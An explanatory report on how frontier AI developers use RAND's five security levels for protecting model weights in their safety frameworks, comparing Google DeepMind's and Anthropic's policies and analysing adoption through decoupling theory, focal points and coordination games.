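# Why frontier AI developers adopted RAND's security levels

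## RAND's security levels and the frameworks that cite them

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI developer protects its models from theft. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop a particular kind of attacker, from amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1) to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use the scale to state their security goals, although RAND cannot require them to and they could have written their own.

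### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model is far cheaper. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might work it out from the weights.

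Many of the safeguards on a commercial model are separate from its weights. The developer can filter and log the requests that customers send to its servers, and can close their accounts. Someone who steals the weights can avoid these controls by running the model on their own machines. The stolen copy keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them. A leaked copy also cannot be recalled. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing reports about Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

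Developers had reasons to guard their weights before anyone offered them a scale of security levels. In late 2023, months before RAND's final report came out, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, estimated in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that protecting "that one file" took almost half of his working time. His estimate is a reason to be careful about crediting the report with a developer's security effort.

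### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND's researchers first sorted attackers' operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the skill, time and money behind them, then defined one security level to match each class. The sizes in the table are rough upper limits from the definitions that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full.

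| Level | Attacker class | Size of the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some security knowledge, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist trying known tricks on many targets at once |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | A lone hacker looking for any company with a careless setup |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money and far more access | A disgruntled employee |
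| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine job |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A leading cyber power that has made these weights a national priority |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 includes both a criminal gang and an angry researcher, who attack in quite different ways. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and its SL3 measures cover both.

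The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in more than one class. According to RAND, a top cyber power can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. "Secure against state actors" could therefore mean either SL4 or SL5, although the attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5.

RAND also makes weaker claims for its higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, partly because a model that serves customers over the internet is so exposed, and suggested that the missing security measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Engineers have since begun to write down what SL5 would require, in a first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and in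 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for buildings that would run trained models at SL5.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the research know-how behind a model. They also renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights, but kept the same attacker classes.

### Goals and benchmarks

There are two layers to each level, and much depends on which one a developer has in mind when it writes "SL3".

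Each level has a security goal and a list of benchmark measures. The goal specifies which attackers the defences should stop, but not how. The measures are the concrete controls of an example system that might meet the goal, and each level adds to the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and outsiders review the company's security. SL3 adds an interface that makes it hard for authorised staff to copy the weights, a programme against insider threats, and an elite outside "red team" that attacks the company to find its weak points. At SL4, the hardware itself limits how fast data can leave the weight servers. SL5 requires a network with no connection to the outside world (except for models in production use) and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. The number of independent layers of defence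 rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND's researchers wrote that the benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and that they should inform a security team's decisions without superseding them. A developer that announces SL3 with half of the SL3 measures missing has therefore broken no RAND rule. But the researchers also describe the measures as estimated minimum requirements for a system that meets the level's goal, which is somewhat in tension with the first statement. The sensible reading is that a developer may reach the goal by another route, but one that falls far short of the list probably hasn't reached it.

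The lists of measures also become less certain at higher levels. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A commitment to SL4 is therefore fairly specific about which attackers a developer wants to stop, but much less specific about what it will build to stop them.

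### Where the levels meet company policy

Developers state these goals in their safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, but they work in much the same way. The developer describes how a model could cause severe harm, sets a capability threshold at which that harm becomes a serious prospect, and tests its models against it. When a model reaches or approaches the threshold, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Some limit what customers can do with the model. Others protect the weights, because limits on customers don't restrict someone who steals them.

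One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must meet a higher standard of safeguards, according to the version of the policy that the evaluation group METR examined for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's framework has two tiers. A model at the "High" threshold needs appropriate security controls during development and further safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold needs both during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

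A rule of this kind has to specify how much security is enough, and the early frameworks gave little detail on that. According to RAND's 2024 report, the frameworks often based their security levels on which attackers a model should withstand, but lacked concrete plans for security measures. The report offers its new scale as a "rough blueprint" for filling that gap. The levels therefore fit the frameworks well partly because RAND designed them to. Its researchers also wanted a language that developers and policymakers could share.

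The main dates are these:

- In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework.
- Later in 2023 RAND's interim report on weight security was in circulation, with about 40 distinct ways to steal weights. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework that December.
- In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, to publish frameworks of this kind. On 30 May RAND's newsletter announced the final report with the five levels.
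- By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR found measures to protect weights in eleven of them.

The first frameworks came out before RAND's final scale, so the companies that wrote them chose its wording later. Companies that wrote their first framework after the Seoul summit had promised to publish one, and the finished scale came out in the same month as that promise. Dates alone can't show how much these companies were influenced by the scale's appeal and how much by the pressure to publish something.

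### Telling words from security

A developer's adoption of RAND's security levels is substantive if it leads the developer to pay for security it would not otherwise have built, and rhetorical if the developer uses RAND's vocabulary but its security practices are the same as they would have been anyway. A company with excellent security can still be a rhetorical adopter, if fear of losing its model weights would have led it to build the same defences without RAND's scale.

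A different failure is decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt policies and departments because outsiders regard them as proper, and that doing so wins legitimacy whether or not the work improves. When the official rules get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them on paper but doesn't follow them in practice. Its goals become vague and inspection becomes ceremonial. Data on results also tend to disappear. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals prefer to count treatments and ignore cure rates.

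Meyer and Rowan expected this most where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Weight security seems to be such a case, because outsiders can't tell a company that nobody has attacked from one that hasn't noticed a theft. RAND points out that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in one industry to have similar formal structures but widely varying practices. Their theory would therefore predict frameworks with matching security levels, but developers with a real common standard would produce them too, so the match doesn't show whether developers share such a standard.

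Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that decoupling, a gap between policy and practice, can be deliberate or can emerge when parts of a firm respond without coordination. A developer whose security falls short of its framework is therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap from one between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. For example, a developer could keep its word by installing every SL4 measure and still lose its model weights to an OC4 operation because the benchmark was inadequate.

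*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American regimes that enforce security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found four elements critical to compliance: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Firms complied less where one of these was weak. A voluntary framework has to supply its own substitutes for these elements, and an outsider can look for five signs that it does.

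- The developer names controls as well as a level. Unusual ones count for most. Multifactor authentication is an SL1 measure that many companies had anyway, while a hardware limit on data leaving the weight servers is hard to explain except as protection for something like weights.
- There is a deadline. A goal without one can stay in the future for good, and Meyer and Rowan list the promise of reform among the ways in which organisations live with rules they don't follow.
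- Somebody outside the company checks, with enough access to find a failure and the freedom to report it.
- The developer gives something up, such as money, research speed or a release date. RAND expected SL4 to demand significant compromises on productivity and convenience, so a company that claims SL4 and reports no inconvenience deserves some suspicion.
- Missing the goal has a consequence. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, though such a clause shows its worth only when a developer misses a goal and has to stop.

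These signs are more useful for detecting decoupling than for proving substantive adoption, since a developer could show all five and still have acted for commercial reasons. Good evidence that the scale influenced a developer would be a security control that it added after making its commitment, that closely follows RAND's benchmarks, and that customers or ordinary fear of theft would not have prompted. Such evidence will be rare because developers keep most details of their security private, often for good reason.

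Competing developers may have one reason for describing their security goals in RAND's terms and another for spending what they do on protecting model weights. Building SL3 is far more expensive than writing "SL3" in a policy, which costs almost nothing, and developers already wanted to keep hundred-million-dollar weights from rivals before RAND's scale existed.

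## Which developers use RAND's levels, and how exactly

Almost every developer with a safety framework commits to protecting its model weights, but few measure that protection on RAND's scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from twelve companies' frameworks. In those excerpts, only Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, mention RAND, and only Google DeepMind names a level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of 8 July 2026, also names a level, SL4. The total is therefore at least three of the twelve companies, since METR quoted excerpts rather than whole frameworks.

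### Twelve frameworks, four groups

The rows below for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on their 2026 documents (for Google DeepMind, the *Frontier Safety Framework*). The other ten rows are based on METR's quotations from the documents current in December 2025.

| Developer | Version | Group | What it writes about protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Names a RAND level | "Security Level 2+" for misuse, levels 3 and 4 for AI research |
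| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Names a RAND level | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry |
| Magic | Current in December 2025 | Cites the report only | Measures based on RAND's recommendations |
| Microsoft | Current in December 2025 | Describes attackers | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models |
| xAI | Current in December 2025 | Describes attackers | "A motivated non-state actor" |
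| G42 | Current in December 2025 | Describes attackers | Its own four levels, the top ones against thieves with state support |
| OpenAI | 2, current in December 2025 | Neither | Six kinds of security practice for models at the "High" threshold |
| Meta | Current in December 2025 | Neither | Limits on access, and protection against hacking |
| Amazon | Current in December 2025 | Neither | Named controls in its own cloud |
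| NVIDIA | Current in December 2025 | Neither | Weights restricted to essential staff at first |
| Cohere | Current in December 2025 | Neither | General company security controls |
| Naver | Current in December 2025 | Neither | No weight security that METR could find |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Cohere, a Canadian developer, lists insider threats alongside malware and phishing, but doesn't commit to stopping any particular class of attacker.

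OpenAI's place in the table is the most surprising, because it was one of the first companies to write a framework. For models at its "High" threshold, it requires threat modelling, defence in depth, access management, secure development, operational security and auditing. That list doesn't show whether OpenAI means to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency. Amazon doesn't specify an attacker either, but it describes its controls in unusual detail, including isolated networks, a named encryption standard and hardware security tokens for staff. The lack of a RAND level therefore isn't evidence of weaker security, or even of a vaguer document. However, Amazon presents these controls as its existing practice, so they don't show that its framework led it to build anything.

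The companies that describe attackers without naming RAND still come close to its levels. Microsoft wants high-risk models to withstand "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is very nearly RAND's attacker class OC3. For critical-risk models, it expects to need physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and RAND lists a control of that kind among its SL4 measures. The wording doesn't show whether Microsoft used RAND's report or its security staff simply think as RAND's experts do.

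G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has its own numbered security levels, so two developers could both claim "security level 2" and mean protection against attackers of very different strength. G42's level 2 should make theft "highly unlikely" even for a state-sponsored organisation, while RAND's SL2 is meant to stop a single professional with about $10,000.

Four more companies signed the Seoul commitments after the summit, but not every signatory has published a framework that could cite RAND's levels. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Several of the six without a framework release the weights of many of their models publicly, and a scale for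 preventing theft is of little use for those models.

### Anthropic's change of vocabulary

Anthropic had its own scale before RAND had one. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) set standards for both customer access and security. The 14 May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already defines the security standards by type of attacker. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 should protect against theft by non-state adversaries, and ASL-4 against theft by states.

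The attackers in scope for ASL-3, as METR quoted them, include hacktivists, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. State-sponsored programmes are also in scope, but only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. RAND divides attackers in a similar way, but the two scales don't match exactly. ASL-3 covers roughly the same attackers as SL3, plus a little state activity.

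Anthropic already had a way to rank attackers, so it didn't need RAND's levels for that. By July 2026 it had stopped organising its recommendations around ASLs and instead asked for a strong argument that a model is safe. Its recommendations for the whole industry name SL4 for models that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For its own plans, Anthropic still refers to "ASL-3 protections". It counts as an adopter because it uses RAND's term, but it has not promised to meet SL4.

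### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has used RAND's work the longest and in the most detail. It lists four versions of its framework, and how it used RAND's work changed in each.

| Version | Misuse thresholds | AI research much faster | AI research fully automated | Concrete measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | No level assigned | No level assigned | No level assigned | Listed for each step of its own scale |
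| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | RAND SL2 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | None listed |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Brief examples in footnotes |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Level 2+ | Level 3 | Level 4 | Longer examples for 2+, brief ones for 3 and 4 |

The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out about two weeks before RAND announced its final report, and cites an earlier RAND working paper. Google used its own scale, from 0 to 4, and noted which RAND level each step above zero roughly matched. Step 1 was "approximately RAND L3" and step 4 was approximately L5. Each step had concrete measures. At step 3, for example, staff could reach the models only through "hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging". Microsoft's framework has almost exactly the same phrase, so one company probably copied the other or both drew on a common source.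 Either way, security wording can spread between frameworks without any mention of RAND.

At that stage Google had security levels but no rule for when to apply them. It had not yet matched the levels to its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, and left that for later work.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) matched its thresholds to RAND's levels and dropped the company's own scale. For every misuse or AI research threshold, it recommends security "generally aligned with" a RAND level: SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and SL4 for one that can fully automate AI research. Google added that the whole field must take on SL4. The framework no longer lists security measures in its level descriptions and no longer includes a counterpart to SL5.

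Google did not say in 2024 which models would need which level of security, so calling its move from "approximately RAND L3" to SL2 a retreat would overstate the change. But its 2024 scale had no level between ordinary industry security and RAND's third level, and SL2, which it later chose for misuse, falls in that gap.

Google argued for SL2 on the grounds that the people such a model would help most are poorly equipped to steal it. A would-be terrorist with few resources would gain a lot from a model that can explain how to make a weapon, but is unlikely to be able to break into Google. The weakness in this argument is that someone more capable, such as a criminal group, could steal the weights and publish or sell them. Google itself wrote that a leak "could be highly damaging". For cyberattacks, Google argued that defences may improve alongside the models, which makes the harm from a theft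 too uncertain to justify security that slows down research.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the blog post that launched version 2.0, credits "wider research" and doesn't name RAND as the source of the levels. That omission would be odd if Google had wanted RAND's name mainly for public effect.

By September 2025, Google DeepMind had also removed the RAND label from the table of thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The entries in version 3.0 read "Security level 2", and a footnote explains that level N means security generally aligned with RAND's SL N. Google added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale, also at level 2. The footnotes again give brief examples of security measures, such as preventing any one person from accessing the weights without someone else's involvement (level 3) and isolating the weights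 (level 4).

### What "Security Level 2+" adds

In version 3.1 Google DeepMind created Security Level 2+, a half step that RAND's scale doesn't have, and applied it to all three kinds of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The level starts from SL2 and adds defences against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors".

Those are the attackers RAND put in OC3, the class SL3 is meant to stop. Google's examples also overlap with RAND's SL3 measures. They include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks, red-teaming that imitates well-resourced adversaries, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. But Google argues in the same document that the people a weapons-capable model would help most are unlikely to pose as great a threat to its weights as OC3 groups do.

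Google most likely wanted some of SL3's protection without the disruption SL3 would cause. It reserves for level 3 the controls that would most hinder its researchers, especially the ban on access by one person acting alone. That may be sensible, but RAND didn't define 2+, the level Google recommends for misuse, so outsiders can't look up what it should stop. They have to rely on Google's description, which says only that the extra measures "may include" the examples it gives.

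A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* as a real strengthening at a time of growing concern about insiders. The researcher criticised the new governance section for not stating who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and noted that 3.1 was the only version Google published without a press release. Google would presumably have publicised the higher security level if it had been purely for show.

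Google DeepMind still uses the framework. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assessed a new model against the framework's thresholds and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Given that finding, the level 3 recommendation would not yet apply to Argon, and the level 4 recommendation is further from applying.

### Goals without benchmarks

Since version 2.0, Google has specified that its levels align with "the security goals and principles" in RAND's report, not the benchmarks. To support this, Google DeepMind quotes RAND's caution about the benchmarks but omits RAND's description of them as estimated minimum requirements. That description would make the benchmarks harder to set aside.

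Google comes close to explaining its choice in two further remarks. It expects the measures behind each level to "evolve substantially", because AI security is an active area of research. For the AI research thresholds, it concedes that RAND didn't design the scale for this case, but uses it "at present" as "the most useful reference in this area". That reason is believable, since Google needed some way to rank security.

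Companies could test themselves against RAND's goals alone, because RAND describes its attackers in numbers, such as their budget. For SL2, a company could hire one professional to attack its systems with the budget RAND specifies and see whether the attack succeeds. Google reports that it runs penetration tests on its security infrastructure, in which testers try to break in, but the framework gives no results by level. Without the benchmarks or published test results, outsiders have little to check a claim of reaching SL2 against.

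The rest of the wording loosens the commitment further. The levels are recommendations for the whole field, and Google can accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or because the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If Google trained a model that crossed the weapons threshold and protected it slightly less well than SL2, it would be very hard to show that Google had broken its commitment.

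*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment of such wording. In it, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

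Stelling and colleagues' main complaint is that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept its promise. They single out phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". "Generally aligned with" has the same fault, because it doesn't specify how large a departure from SL2 would count as a failure. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could all lower their standards together. Google's allowance for matching other companies' security creates this risk.

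These scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company acts on it. They also cover much more than security, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Still, Anthropic got the top score in 2025, when its security standards were its own ASLs, so the use of RAND's vocabulary did not separate the stronger frameworks from the weaker ones.

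### The pattern to explain

Google DeepMind was the third frontier company with a framework, according to the GovAI review. The nine companies in METR's comparison that followed it therefore wrote their first frameworks when RAND's finished scale was available or about to be. Borrowing should be most attractive to companies without a scale of their own, yet only Magic among these nine cites RAND in METR's quotations. The two companies that name RAND's levels, Google and Anthropic, already had their own scales. Google dropped its scale within nine months, while Anthropic's thresholds still required ASLs in May 2025.

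This is hard to explain if the scale spread simply because it saved work or because everyone copied the leaders. It is easier to explain if RAND's levels appeal mostly to developers that have already tried to rank attackers themselves and found it difficult, though two companies are weak evidence for that.

The companies also took different things from the report, so citing it doesn't mean they share a standard. Google adopted the goals but declined the benchmarks. Magic cites RAND for measures, such as hardening the security of its weights and code and separating internal access, but names no level. Anthropic's phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4" could refer to the attackers SL4 should stop or to the controls RAND lists for it.

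Developers refer to RAND's SL4 only when they write about what the whole industry should do. For thresholds nearer to today's models, Google recommends a level that RAND never defined, and Anthropic keeps its own ASL-3. Developers use RAND's name most readily for the security they are furthest from promising on their own, and an explanation of their wording has to account for this.

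## A shared scale as a coordination point

Developers may have adopted RAND's levels because each of them gains from describing security in the same terms as its rivals. That would help explain why they use RAND's terms for security that none of them will promise alone, since an industry-wide goal needs terms that every developer understands. But a shared scale helps developers agree on what to call the goal much more than it helps them agree to pay for it, which is harder.

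### Why RAND's scale stands out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people make matching choices when they can't talk to each other. He answered that they pick an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. An option can be a focal point even if it isn't the best one, as long as each person expects the other to expect it too.

Schelling thought that even enemies could coordinate on a prominent point. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* retells his example of two armies that stop at the same prominent place although their commanders never communicate. One side may end up with less territory or poorer resources, but Schelling argued that it would accept the line because each side already expects the other to stop there.

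In late 2024, a developer stating a security goal could describe attackers in its own words, cite a general standard for corporate security, borrow another developer's scale or use RAND's. RAND's scale stood out because it was specific to model weights and had five numbered levels that were easy to cite. It had also come out in the month when sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and it did not belong to a competitor. Anthropic's ASLs were older, but a rival that adopted them would have depended on definitions that Anthropic could change, and in 2026 Anthropic stopped specifying the higher levels.

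Focal points matter most when people can't communicate, though, and developers can read each other's frameworks. A company that writes its framework later can copy an earlier one. Matching should therefore be easier for developers than for Schelling's commanders, yet only three of the twelve companies in METR's comparison are known to cite RAND in their frameworks. Either the companies gain little from matching, or something leads them to make different choices.

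### How small differences weaken a focal point

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when two people want to match but each prefers a different match. In unpaid pilots, students imagined choosing between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Each player would get $100 if both picked the same building and nothing otherwise. About 90% chose the Sears Tower, according to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of research on how people reason in games. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that matching on the Sears Tower would pay one player $100 and the other $101, while matching on the AT&T Building would reverse those amounts. The share choosing the Sears Tower fell to about 60%, and to about half when the larger amount was $110.

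The paid version used the plain labels X and Y. Each student played anonymously against a classmate, and the two won money only if they chose the same letter (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, *Web Appendix*). Van Elten and Penczynski repeated the game with 142 students in Germany, using the same payoff numbers in a laboratory currency (*Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, 2019). The matching rates below are the share of all possible pairs of players who would have matched. Two players choosing by coin toss would match half the time.

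| Payoffs if both choose X (reversed for Y) | Player 1s choosing X, 2008 | Player 2s choosing X, 2008 | Matching rate, 2008 | Matching rate, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% | 93% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% | 49% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% | 50% |

In the 2008 game, a ten-cent difference between the two players' payoffs pushed the matching rate below chance. Most players chose the letter that paid their partner more, out of something like politeness, and so failed to match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the letter that paid themselves more, which also led to mismatches.

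Van Elten and Penczynski also had players explain their choices to a teammate, and the explanations suggest why players failed to coordinate. Nearly all the players who reasoned about the other side started from the labels when payoffs were equal, but about one in ten did when payoffs differed. Most of the rest started from who would earn more. One player in the game with the smallest payoff difference wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", and expected the other team to think the same.

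Higher stakes don't seem to solve this. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that larger rewards improved matching when payoffs were equal but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. So the importance of AI security alone is not a reason to expect developers to agree.

Focal points can work even when people have preferences. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* calls the view that they can't "clearly too extreme", and cites a study of 33 games with conflicting interests in which some results fitted focal points and others didn't. The players in the 2008 experiment were also strangers who made one choice in silence, while developers can revise their frameworks after seeing what others wrote.

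Developers' interests probably conflict more over what SL3 requires than over its name. A company that already restricts its staff's access to weights would prefer a strict reading, while one whose researchers need wide access would prefer a loose one. The experiments suggest that such companies could agree on the names and attacker classes but come to differ on the controls. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals without the benchmarks and then added a level of its own. But a company that only wanted to avoid costly controls would have done the same, so this is only weak evidence for coordination.

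### The wording game and the spending game

Developers face two separate choices, and a focal point does different work in each.

Choosing terms for security goals is a coordination game among developers. Matching terms make the goals easier to compare and discuss, so a company that uses RAND's scale has little to gain from abandoning it while others use it. Anyone can check whether a company has kept to the common terms by reading its framework. A focal point is enough to coordinate the companies' wording, provided that they don't disagree too strongly about which terms to use.

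In the spending game, a developer and its rival each decide whether to pay for strong security, such as SL4. The payoffs combine commercial success with the benefit of a safer industry, and the numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival secures | Rival doesn't secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer secures** | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
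| **Developer doesn't secure** | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each developer gets a payoff of 8 if both secure their weights and 4 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0, because it pays for the security, falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's stolen model. The rival avoids that expense and gets 5.

Economists call this an assurance game. Each developer prefers to secure if the other does, since 8 is more than 5, and prefers not to if the other doesn't, since 4 is more than 0. The decision depends on *p*, the probability that the rival secures:

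- Securing pays 8*p* on average.
- Not securing pays 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is 4 + *p*.
- Securing is at least as good when 8*p* ≥ 4 + *p*, so when *p* ≥ 4/7, or about 57%.

A developer that thinks its rival is as likely as not to pay for security should therefore keep its money, even though both would be better off if both paid. A shared vocabulary could help in this game if it raised *p*, the probability that the rival pays, from, say, 50% to 60%.

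The condition gets much harder to meet with more companies. Suppose there are twelve developers, and a single insecure one removes the benefit for everyone. If a developer's eleven rivals decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to secure for there to be a 4/7 chance that all of them do.

Suppose the payoff for being the only developer not to secure rises from 5 to 9, perhaps because a company that saves on security while its rival slows down can take the lead. Not securing then yields 9 rather than 8 if the rival secures, and 4 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Since not securing is better in both cases, the value of *p* no longer matters, and both developers end up with 4 when they could have had 8 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no choice of vocabulary resolves it, because each developer would do better by not securing even if it were certain that its rival would keep its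 word.

A penalty could restore the assurance game in this second version. If the expected fine for staying insecure is more than 1, securing becomes the better reply to a rival that secures. If it is more than 4, securing is better whatever the rival does. But the expected fine depends on the chance of getting caught. A fine of 10 that inspectors impose on one offender in twenty gives an expected fine of only 0.5, which is too small to change a developer's best choice.

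Some security needs no coordination. If securing alone had a payoff of 5 instead of 0 in the original game, because it protected trade secrets at modest cost, a developer would choose to secure regardless of what its rival did. This probably describes SL2 and much of SL3. Explaining its 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that higher standards might be impossible without collective action. The spending game therefore matters mainly for SL4 and SL5.

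### Promises that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind comes close to describing an assurance game. It writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the entire field applies them, and will be "of limited social utility if not". It repeats this condition for SL4. But Google also calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good". People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay for it, which is the usual reason for letting others pay. That sounds more like a game in which each developer does best by leaving the others to pay for security.

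Google's allowance for matching other companies' security would keep everyone at the level they had already reached, whether that level was secure or insecure.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has a table with two columns for each capability threshold. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists what it recommends for the whole industry. "RAND SL4" appears only in the industry column. For models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate research, it plans ambitious security research projects but doesn't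 specify a RAND level.

The recommendation for SL4 also depends on who cooperates. Anthropic wants security that can stop the most capable plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Participants in such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so a successful agreement could lower the level of security they need. A common number such as SL4 is only a rough guide to that level.

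Anthropic's reason for the split was a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

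It also made three commitments that depend on competitors. In Anthropic's version 3.4, of July 2026, they read as follows:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed while it keeps a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay as needed until it does.
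- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The second commitment almost exactly matches how a player should behave in an assurance game, but it requires "strong evidence" about every competitor, which is a far stricter condition than a probability of 4/7. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

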